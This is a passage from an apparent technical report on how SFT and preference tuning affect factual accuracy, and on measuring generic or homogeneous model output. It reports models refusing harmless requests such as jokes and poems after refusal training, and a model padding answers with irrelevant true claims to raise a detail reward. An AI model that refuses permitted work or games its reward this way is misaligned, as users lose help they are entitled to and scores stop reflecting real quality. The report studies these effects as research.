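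The share of supported claims leaves out refusals, so a fair comparison uses only the 248 people both models wrote about. For these people, the ordinary SFT model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography (49 per cent true), and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56 per cent true). So of Recall Rewrite's 20-point gain, roughly 12 points come from declining to write about people the ordinary model handled badly, and roughly 8 from writing more accurate biographies.

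Most of these refusals were sensible. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40 per cent of the ordinary model's claims were true. It had described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer, for instance. Going by the averages, the refusals removed about 5,100 false claims and 1,400 true ones. On WildHalu, a second test that covers a wider range of topics, the model refused 55 of 500 prompts, and the share of supported claims rose from 76.6 to 84.2 per cent. The refusals on this test were less well chosen. For example, the model refused a prompt about the blood thinner Lovenox, even though all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were supported.

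The number of refusals in the training data has a large effect. When the researchers cut it from 302 to 100, the model refused only 66 biographies and the share of supported claims was 43.9 per cent, slightly below that of UNIT-cut. But refusal examples weren't enough by themselves. In another experiment, every training set had 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and only the mix of claims in the ordinary answers varied.

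| Known claims, as a share of the knowledge-dependent ones | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals to copy was the same, but the model didn't learn to refuse unless its other examples stayed within what the base model could recall. This fits learned guessing well and is the best evidence here that unknown claims in SFT data affect long answers. But the effect doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown claims, since accuracy was almost the same at 50 per cent as at zero. The answers also had fewer claims in the lower rows, and the experiment used only one model and one dataset. The full Recall Rewrite method did work on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, where the share of supported claims rose from 37.3 to 47.3 per cent, with 120 refusals.

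Short answers show a similar trade-off. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers in Unknown training examples with "I don't know", PaLM 2-S's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43 to 62 per cent. But it answered only 59 per cent of all questions, so the share it got right overall fell from 43 to 36 per cent.

Recall Rewrite also leads to unnecessary refusals on open-ended tasks. On a test of following instructions, its model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps, which need little or no factual knowledge. The model learned to do this from its training data, in which the rewriter had replaced answers to prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. Keeping the original answers to creative prompts, and allowing refusals only when a claim has been removed, would probably prevent most of these refusals.

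## Tracing factual errors to preference tuning

If the SFT checkpoint correctly dates the London bus study to 1953 but the preference-tuned checkpoint dates it to 1973, preference tuning probably caused the error. The judges may have chosen answers with false claims. Or they may have chosen accurate answers that differed from the rejected ones mainly in length or layout, and learning that difference may have weakened the model's recall of facts. Fact-checking the preference data helps distinguish between these explanations.

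### Counting the wrong choices

The first test is to fact-check both answers in several hundred randomly drawn preference pairs, without knowing which answer the judge chose. The table gives invented counts for 400 pairs.

| | Rejected answer accurate | Rejected answer has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer accurate | 150 | 70 |
| Chosen answer has an error | 50 | 130 |

Only the 120 pairs with one accurate and one faulty answer show how the judge treats errors. The judge chose the faulty answer in 50 of them (42 per cent, 95 per cent interval 33 to 51) and the accurate one in the other 70. The labels therefore favour accuracy by a net of only 20 pairs in 400, and a preference for structured answers, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues found among annotators, could easily outweigh that.

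It is fairer to compare long answers by factual precision than by whether they contain an error, because even a very accurate long answer often does. One answer should count as less accurate than another only if its precision is at least, say, 10 points lower.

A language model can do most of the checking, but people should recheck a sample. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious items in the factuality part of a reward-model test, where two LLM judges had to agree on every label. In about half of these items, the answer labeled accurate was faulty, for example because it invented something or vaguely declined to answer.

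To trace a particular error, the tester should also search the whole dataset for its topic. Several pairs with "1973" in the chosen answer would directly explain the wrong date.

### Flipping the labels

Chaduvula and colleagues turned this check into a training method called F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$). When the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. In the exercise pair, the answer with the correct date of 1953 would become the chosen one. All other pairs keep the judge's preference.

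The method also adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)-\lambda\,(h_l-h_w)]\big)$$

The term $h_l-h_w$ is 1 when a factual answer is paired with a hallucinated one and 0 otherwise, and the main runs used $\lambda=100$. For example, with $\beta=0.1$, a pair in ordinary DPO has lost most of its weight in the update once the gap between the two answers reaches 20. With the margin, the weight starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.05 only at a gap of 100. The model therefore keeps learning from pairs that differ in accuracy at gaps where ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

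The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini scored a model's answers to held-out prompts below 5 out of 10 for factuality. All seven models had already gone through instruction tuning.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
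| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, though some of the changes are small. The rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 prompts, so the rise for Qwen2.5-14B is about four answers. F-DPO improved six of the seven models.

Both parts of the method seem to help. On Qwen2.5-14B, flipping alone cut ordinary DPO's rate from 8.0 to 3.6 per cent, the margin alone cut it to 3.2, and the two together cut it to 0.8. The formula suggests that the margin works without flipping because it makes the model practically ignore mislabelled pairs. For these pairs, $h_l-h_w$ is −1, which makes the loss almost zero. A developer who doesn't trust the fact labels enough to reverse a human preference might therefore get much of the benefit by deleting the suspect pairs.

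The size of these gains is doubtful, because the scores measure more than false claims. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, and it was instructed to label vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model goes along with the request and gets 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that its answer promotes illegal acts, while the F-DPO model objects and gets 9. Some of the measured improvement is therefore probably in refusing requests rather than in factual accuracy.

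On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the gains nearly disappeared. Ordinary DPO still raised the rate in six of seven models, but F-DPO improved on the starting model in only four. Qwen3-8B, the most successful model in the table, went from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent.

The training data also included correct answers into which a language model had planted two or three errors, and the researchers balanced the different kinds of pair. The dataset therefore can't show how often judges naturally prefer the less accurate answer. Planted errors may also be too easy to spot. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, so a model trained on planted errors may learn to avoid errors made on request rather than natural ones.

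### When both answers are right

Correct fact labels don't remove the second cause. In a DPO update, the effects of whatever the two answers have in common roughly cancel. If both answers give 1953 and only one has headings, the update mostly affects the model's use of headings. From the first training step, the model starts to learn any feature that is more common in chosen answers across the dataset, even if it is unrelated to quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which credits the analysis to Moya and others, identifies a second route, in which a surface feature gains influence because it is correlated with quality.

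In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied an extreme case. They trained models on documents containing new facts, then used DPO to improve recall of those facts. The chosen answers were reference answers based on the documents, and the rejected ones were the model's own. The usual recipe relies on the rejected answers being wrong, but an LLM judge rated about 67 per cent of them factually right on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories, and 85 per cent on AToKE, which covers facts that change over time, such as a footballer's team. In those pairs, DPO made correct answers less likely because of their length and wording.

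The researchers ran the AToKE experiment on three models. The last column shows their corrected method, SD-DPO.

| Model | Rejected answers that were right | Accuracy before DPO | Ordinary DPO | SD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did serious damage only where most of the rejected answers were correct. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the mechanism predicts this pattern. On QuALITY, KTO, which marks single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing pairs, also marked correct answers as undesirable and failed to improve accuracy.

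DPO also changed the form of the answers. On the story questions, the rejected answers were longer than the chosen ones in at least 98 per cent of pairs. The model averaged 28 words per answer before DPO and 15 after it, far fewer than even the chosen answers (61 words in the multiple-choice format). Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to training against long answers, which they say also discouraged the model from giving reasons. The 15-word average depends on the learning rate; at twice the rate, the average was 223 words and more than a third of the answers broke the required format.

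SD-DPO reverses the preference in every pair whose rejected answer is right, and gives the reversed pairs a weight of

$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 300 pairs have a wrong rejected answer. Then $w$ is one half, and 200 reversed pairs at half weight push against the chosen style exactly as hard as the 100 ordinary pairs push toward it. The difference in facts remains. The balance is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

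This raised accuracy on the story questions from 56.2 per cent to an average of 58.6 per cent over three runs (standard deviation 1.75). A method that only equalises the effect of length reached 57.3 per cent in a single run, so length is probably only part of the problem.

The correction eventually made answers too long. They averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last one. Reversing a pair makes the chosen answer less likely, including the token that ends it, and in early runs the model couldn't stop writing. Even after the researchers left that token out of the loss, 14 per cent of answers at the last checkpoint ran past 1,000 words, and one of them repeated the same sentence 23 times. The accuracy figure covers only the option the model picked. When it picked wrongly, it typically told a coherent but false version of the story as confidently as when it picked correctly,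 which would be a new source of errors in open-ended answers.

Most preference datasets are less lopsided than this one, which always paired a reference answer with one of the model's own. A developer can check how lopsided a dataset is by comparing the average length, number of list items and number of claims of chosen and rejected answers, using only pairs where both are accurate.

### Pairs that differ only in their facts

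Another way to keep form out of the training signal is to build pairs that hardly differ in form. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had a model write two nearly identical summaries of the same text. They used two automatic metrics to choose the summary that the source supported better, and dropped the 27 to 37 per cent of pairs on which the metrics disagreed. The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts, scored by an automatic measure of how well the source supports the summary.

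| Model | Before | Tuned on overall human preferences | DPO on near-identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Tuning on overall human preferences lowered factual consistency in all three models, though GPT-J improved slightly on a second measure. Results also depended on how similar the two texts in each preference pair were. On news articles, tuning on near-identical pairs raised BART's score from 61.9 to 86.6, while tuning on pairs with very different wording raised it only to 72.0.

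ChatGPT chose the more consistent summaries over the human-preference versions in only 39 to 43 per cent of comparisons, and its explanations suggest that the more consistent summaries left out details the other versions included.

### What a precision reward leaves out

Leaving out details is the easiest way to be accurate, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this in long answers. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, which had already gone through instruction tuning, they compared three kinds of training, all with VeriScore as the fact-checker:

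1. For SFT, the model wrote ten answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest precision. The answers were its own, which limits the risk of teaching it facts it doesn't know.
2. For DPO, they picked the two of ten answers that differed most in precision. The difference had to exceed 10 points, and the lengths had to be within about 10 per cent of each other. Without the second condition, the more precise answer would usually be the shorter one, and the model would learn to be brief.
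3. For online reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers at a time during training, and the update favoured those with above-average rewards.

The reward in the third method has three parts. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, it is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{an LLM judge prefers it to the original model's answer}]$$

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third is meant to reward relevance. On precision alone, an answer with 8 of 8 claims supported scores 0.89, and a longer one with 30 of 40 scores 0.73. With $\lambda=0.1$ the scores are 1.11 and 1.08, so the short answer still scores higher. If the judge also prefers only the longer answer and $\mu=0.1$, the longer answer's score rises to 1.18, which is now the higher of the two.

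The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then online, precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
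| SFT, then online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then online, all three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then online, all three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Preference tuning can make a model more accurate when the preferences are based on accuracy. SFT's gain in precision came partly from the model saying less, while DPO raised precision by another 12 points and increased the number of supported claims.

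The model trained with the precision-only reward made more supported claims than the original model, and its answers were no shorter, but GPT-4o rated them lower. Adding a reward for detail lowered the ratings further, because the model padded its answers with true but largely irrelevant statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The relevance term fixed most of this, and the paper's main version has no detail term.

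Online training looks much better than DPO on helpfulness, but the DPO pairs did not account for relevance. The precision-only version of online training is a fairer comparison, and it beats DPO by about 2 points in precision and 6 points in win rate.

VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final scores, though it used different models for each, and no people checked the results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It reran several factuality methods, including FactGRPO, whose reward also combines supported claims, total claims and relevance. For every method that gives long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of such claims because its relevance term was too weak to matter. Another method, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds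 a preference model's score and a length penalty to its factuality reward. A checker that tests whether each claim helps answer the question would address the problem more directly.

Chen and colleagues also found lower precision in two released reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts: 44.7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 against 55.0 for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3 for QwQ 32B against 51.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B. They suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code is the cause. If a model has gone through such a stage, the checkpoint before it needs a separate fact check. Otherwise, evaluators may attribute errors from that later stage to preference tuning.

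### The case that DPO and KTO improve accuracy

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict much of this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, and found that DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers while SFT did worse. On the first three tests below, Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer, and the figure is the share of answers it judged at least as factual as the reference. On the last, a small classifier checked for unsupported claims. All answers were generated at temperature 0.1.

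| Test | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 76.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| AlpacaEval | 62.0% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Instructions with several steps | 75.8% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 83.0% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

At temperature 1, the lead on the first three tests was larger, up to 10 points. But the paper defines factuality on those tests as accuracy and completeness, so a longer answer can do better by covering more. DPO and KTO wrote longer answers than SFT. On AlpacaEval, the judge rated 53 per cent of SFT's answers at least as concise as the reference, compared with 32 per cent of DPO's and 38 per cent of KTO's. The lead disappeared on the summaries, where the classifier did not score completeness.

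The comparison also wasn't quite even, since the SFT model was trained only on the instruction data, while DPO and KTO trained further on a mixture of instruction and safety data. The SFT model may also have been capable of better answers than its score suggested. When a reward model picked the best of 16 SFT answers sampled at temperature 1, the score on the multi-step instructions rose from 75.8 to 82.9 per cent, most of the way to DPO's 85.0.

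The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare DPO with different things. Janiak and colleagues test whether DPO beats SFT, while Chaduvula and colleagues mainly test whether it beats the model it started from. Ordinary DPO can do much better than SFT and still fall slightly short of the starting model, as it did when Chaduvula and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The model scored 50.0 per cent before further training, 37.1 after SFT, 47.2 after ordinary DPO and 58.5 after F-DPO.

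The studies still disagree about Reddit summaries, where Ye and colleagues found that tuning on human preferences lowered factual consistency and Janiak and colleagues found no difference. The most likely reason is the training data, since Ye and colleagues' human preferences were about summaries and AlpacaFarm contains hardly any. None of these studies shows whether ordinary preference data makes the individual claims in a long answer less accurate, and the answer probably varies with the dataset.

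A developer can test this on their own data by training three models from the same SFT checkpoint. The first uses the original preference labels. The second uses the same pairs but flips the preference wherever a fact check contradicts it. The third uses only those pairs from the second set whose answers are similar in length and layout, and the first two sets should be cut to the same size. All three models then answer the same prompts, and a claim-level check measures precision and counts the relevant supported claims. If only the first model's precision falls below the SFT checkpoint's, the judges' choices caused the drop. If the first two models' precision falls but the third's holds, those two learned length and layout at the expense of accuracy.

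## Measuring generic output

Accurate answers can still be generic. People use "generic" for at least four different faults, and a measure that detects one may miss the rest.

| What people call generic | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition within a text | Six sentences in a row start with "Exercise" | Counts of repeated openings and phrases |
| Similarity between one model's answers | Twenty answers all cover the heart, weight, mood and sleep | Cosine similarity of embeddings; effective number of ideas |
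| Similarity between models | Five companies' models all give that list | The same two measures, on answers pooled from several models |
| Distance from human writing | The answers vary, but people would choose other words and topics | A distance between two sets of texts |

A model that writes one lively essay on exercise and gives it to everybody has no repetition within the text, but its answers are all the same. (Readers can catch text that would fit a different prompt with the sentence-by-sentence test for vagueness.)

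### A measure for each fault

Repetition within a text is the easiest sign of generic output to count. A program can count repeated three-word phrases, or runs of three sentences that start with the same word. Rosmine (2026), in *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, found such runs in 17.4 per cent of human web texts, mostly because of lists. A model's count is therefore hard to interpret without the human rate for the same kind of text.

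To compare whole answers, researchers usually use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over all pairs of answers to a prompt gives one figure for that prompt. This is cheap enough for thousands of answers, but the figure mixes ideas with topic, wording, length and layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) separates meaning from form, and finds that models' answers share meaning but differ in form, a split that embedding similarity hides.

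The effective number of ideas measures content more directly. A reader or a language model labels the main idea of each answer, and $p_i$ is the share of answers with idea $i$. Then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally common ideas give 10, and a single idea gives 1. Suppose that eight of ten metaphors compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a candle. The shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, so

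$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp(0.179+0.230+0.230)=\exp(0.639)\approx 1.9$$

The answers contain three ideas, but they are about as varied as if they contained two equally common ones, which would give a result of 2.0. Because the two results are almost the same, it is best to also report the share of the most common idea.

The effective number depends on how finely the reader divides ideas and on how many answers there are, since small samples miss rare ideas. To compare checkpoints, a reader should take the same number of answers from each, shuffle them together, and label them all with one list of ideas.

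For distance from human writing, Rosmine uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $x$ and $x'$ be texts from the model, $y$ and $y'$ texts by people, and $k$ a similarity score computed from embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for very different ones. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over pairs,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

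If the average similarity is 0.8 among the model's texts, 0.5 among the human texts and 0.55 between the two sets, the squared distance is 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.2. A second model whose texts are as varied as the human ones, at 0.5, but have an average similarity of 0.4 to them also gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The first model repeats itself, while the second writes about different things than people do, so the three averages are more informative than the distance alone.

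A simpler distance compares how often each word appears in the two sets, but it reflects little of their content. For one fine-tuned model in Rosmine's post, ten very common tokens, including "the", "is" and the full stop, made up 87 per cent of the squared distance.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use neither embeddings nor labels. A base model reads several answers to the same prompt one after another. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. Let $a_n$ be the base model's surprise at the last of $n$ answers, in bits per byte and averaged over random orders. Strings of random characters would score highest, because nothing helps to predict them, so the researchers multiply by a coherence term:

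$$D=C\times a_n,\qquad C=2^{-\bar h}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average surprise per byte when the base model sees each answer alone. The term falls as the answers become less plausible.

This score correctly classified at best 84.6 per cent of sets of human-written answers as varied or repetitive, compared with 89.7 per cent for a measure based on sentence embeddings. The coherence term also fails in some cases. With Qwen 2.5 3B as the base model, a set of scrambled answers scored 0.29, while a comparable set of coherent answers scored 0.19.

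### What "Artificial Hivemind" found

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of similarity within and between models, and it won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. The study uses a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to chatbots, and its main tests use 100 of them. It covers more than 70 models and reports on 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. A cosine similarity above 0.8 was treated as a sign of convergence.

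The average similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Of all 1,250 answers to each prompt, the 50 that were most alike came from about eight different models on average. Some models gave word-for-word identical answers.

The researchers' main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a weaver. Even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81 per cent of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.7 and 61 per cent were above 0.8. The researchers concluded that a general solution had to come from training.

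Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. Scores from reward models and LLM judges matched the human ratings less well on answers that people considered about equally good. Removing the best and worst answers from a sample lowers almost any correlation, which explains part of that drop. But if a reward model consistently scores some equally good answers above others, training against it would narrow a model's output without improving its quality.

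### Many clusters and one dominant idea

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They gave 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the metaphor prompt for time and 11 other topics, and collected 50 answers per model and topic. Jiang and colleagues also shared with them 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original study's models.

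The two clusters were largely a product of the plot. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of their variation. In the new data, the plots showed only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation, and even then the responses about time formed about six visible groups. Three clustering algorithms that used far more dimensions also found more than two clusters, though they disagreed widely about how many.

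The researchers then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, list everything each metaphor compares time to. Some metaphors make several comparisons, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

| | 15 newer models, 750 answers | 43 original models, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found by the three algorithms | 11, 14 and 31 | 4, 5 and 42 |
| Answers with a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
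| Next most common image | Sculptor, 18.4% | Thief, 4.5% |
| Answers with a weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of images | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the answers don't form two clusters, but their own figures show that the answers are even more concentrated than originally described. Much of the apparent variety comes from 132 answers in which five of the 15 newer models offered a list of metaphors. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85 per cent used a river, and the effective number of images was 1.86, lower than the 2.0 that two equal clusters would give. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute this concentration.

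Answers can also fall into many clusters while sharing one dominant image, because an algorithm can separate river metaphors by their wording or by the point they make. The newer models used the river to make 49 different points about time, such as that nobody can keep a moment. Whether those count as 49 ideas or one depends on what the user wanted. The labels look reliable for this purpose. A second instance of Claude Fable 5, working without the first one's labels, checked 100 of the newer answers and agreed with the first on every one about whether a river was present, though two instances of the same model may make the same mistakes.

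The topic of time also favoured the original claim. Its answers were the second most concentrated of the 12 topics in a separate labelling of 100 answers per topic, with one idea per answer.

| Topic | Share of the commonest idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 1.6 |
| Time | 68.0% | 1.6 |
| The Internet | 62.5% | 2.4 |
| Love | 41.0% | 3.3 |
| Hope | 24.0% | 4.4 |
| Nature | 23.0% | 4.9 |

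The effective numbers are somewhat low because they leave out ideas with fewer than ten answers. The topics still differ enough that a test with one prompt, or even three, could give almost any result.

### How much similarity comes from the prompt

The threshold of 0.8 is harder to defend than the clusters. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which have almost nothing in common. But any two metaphors about time share a topic, a format and some vocabulary, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar answers to the same prompt are when their ideas differ. They used the original study's prompts and 43 of its models, and identified pairs with different ideas by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 prompts and by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts.

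| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, as Jiang and colleagues reported with min-p | – | 81% | 61% |

So between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas exceed the threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, but some of that excess is expected because the original pairs include answers that share an idea. The comparison can't show whether models share ideas more often than people do.

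Average similarity reveals little about how varied the answers are. Suppose that pairs of answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.85 and pairs with different ideas 0.70. If 80 per cent of answers use one idea and 10 per cent use each of two others, two random answers share an idea 66 per cent of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). The average similarity is then 0.66 × 0.85 + 0.34 × 0.70, or about 0.80. It would be 0.70 if every answer had a different idea and 0.85 if all had the same one, a range of only 0.15.

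Cosine similarity scores for pairs that share an idea overlap heavily with scores for pairs that don't. Given one pair of each kind, the pair with the shared idea scores higher only about 73 per cent of the time. Among pairs labelled as having different ideas, median similarity ranges from 0.33 to 0.81 across prompts, so no single threshold can suit every prompt.

The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models is also hard to interpret. If all 25 models wrote interchangeable answers, 50 random ones would come from about 22 models. If each model's answers resembled only one another, the 50 most similar could all come from one model. Eight is closer to the second case, but nobody knows how many people the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 different people wrote them.

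Another calculation in the reanalysis allows a more direct check. Let $Q$ be the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. If every model contributes the same number of answers, then

$$Q_{\text{total}}=Q_{\text{within}}+Q_{\text{between}}$$

where $Q_{\text{within}}$ is the average spread of one model's answers and $Q_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of the models' average vectors. For metaphors about time, the total is 0.301 and the part within models is 0.144, which leaves 0.157, or just over half, for differences between models. Across the 12 topics, that share ranges from 36 to 52 per cent. It would be close to zero if the models were interchangeable. They may differ mainly in length or in their habit of offering menus, but the similarity within each model is clearly stronger than the similarity between them.

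### Rewording the prompt

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the conclusion that only training can help. Min-p sampling had failed to increase variety, but one method's failure proves little about others, and they argued that there was never good evidence for min-p. They tried five rewordings of the prompt on all 12 topics and 15 models. Some asked for a "creative" metaphor, while others told the model to act as a poet known for startling images or to avoid whatever most models would write.

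All five increased the spread of the embeddings. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the number of directions in which the pooled answers varied (their effective rank) from 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers that the labeller could classify to about 35 per cent. However, the share it couldn't classify rose from 20 per cent to about 40, so the later figure covers a smaller and perhaps different part of the output.

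Prompting can therefore change scores on the original study's measure, but it is not yet clear that it gives users more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the reworded prompts produced better or worse metaphors. Tests of this fix should count ideas and have readers judge quality, because strange wording alone can spread the embeddings apart.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. With the plain prompt, the average similarity between answers from one model was 0.805 in the new data, in line with the original result.

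Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026, which is the closest thing to a reply so far. The revision describes "two visually prominent regions" instead of two clusters, says that pairs from different prompts are "not a matched baseline", and treats sampling methods as part of the solution. It keeps the central claim that models show a pronounced hivemind effect.

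### Building a proper baseline

Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. In announcing the award, the Allen School (2026) at the University of Washington suggested that ten people might write ten different metaphors about time, but Jiang and colleagues did not ask any people to write one. The river is also among the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers on three prompts, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

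Studies of stories offer better evidence than the metaphor studies because they include a comparison with human writing. Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took prompts and human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Human raters and three automatic methods compared the plots, and the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Telling the models what to avoid didn't make their stories meaningfully more varied, nor did changing the temperature. However, people choose which Reddit prompts to answer, and they may avoid repeating a story they have already read there, which would make the human stories more varied.

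For a developer's own prompts, a human baseline could work as follows:

1. Choose about a dozen prompts and collect one answer from each of 20 people per prompt. Supervised writing sessions, or texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, make it less likely that a model wrote them.
2. Give people and models the same instructions, including the length, and remove formatting from all the answers.
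3. Take 20 answers from each checkpoint and mix them with the human ones.
4. Have readers who don't know the sources label the main idea of each answer, then compute the effective number and the share of the commonest idea for each source.

If the concern is that different users all receive the same thing, twenty answers from one model should be compared with answers from twenty people. For brainstorming, it would be fairer to compare a list of twenty ideas from the model with twenty ideas from one person. Some prompts also have few natural answers. Most English speakers would complete "as busy as a" with "bee", so a model that does the same isn't collapsing.

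If human answers are too expensive, the developer can use model answers known to differ in idea. The developer labels the ideas in a pool of answers to one prompt, then calculates the average similarity of pairs with different ideas and of pairs that share an idea. These averages estimate how a checkpoint would score on that prompt if its answers were completely varied or completely repetitive, so the developer can compare its actual average with both. Labels that divide ideas too finely count near-identical answers as different, which raises the different-idea average. This baseline also includes any style that all the models share, so it can show that one checkpoint is more repetitive than another, but not that either is more repetitive than people.

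### What rewriting does to human texts

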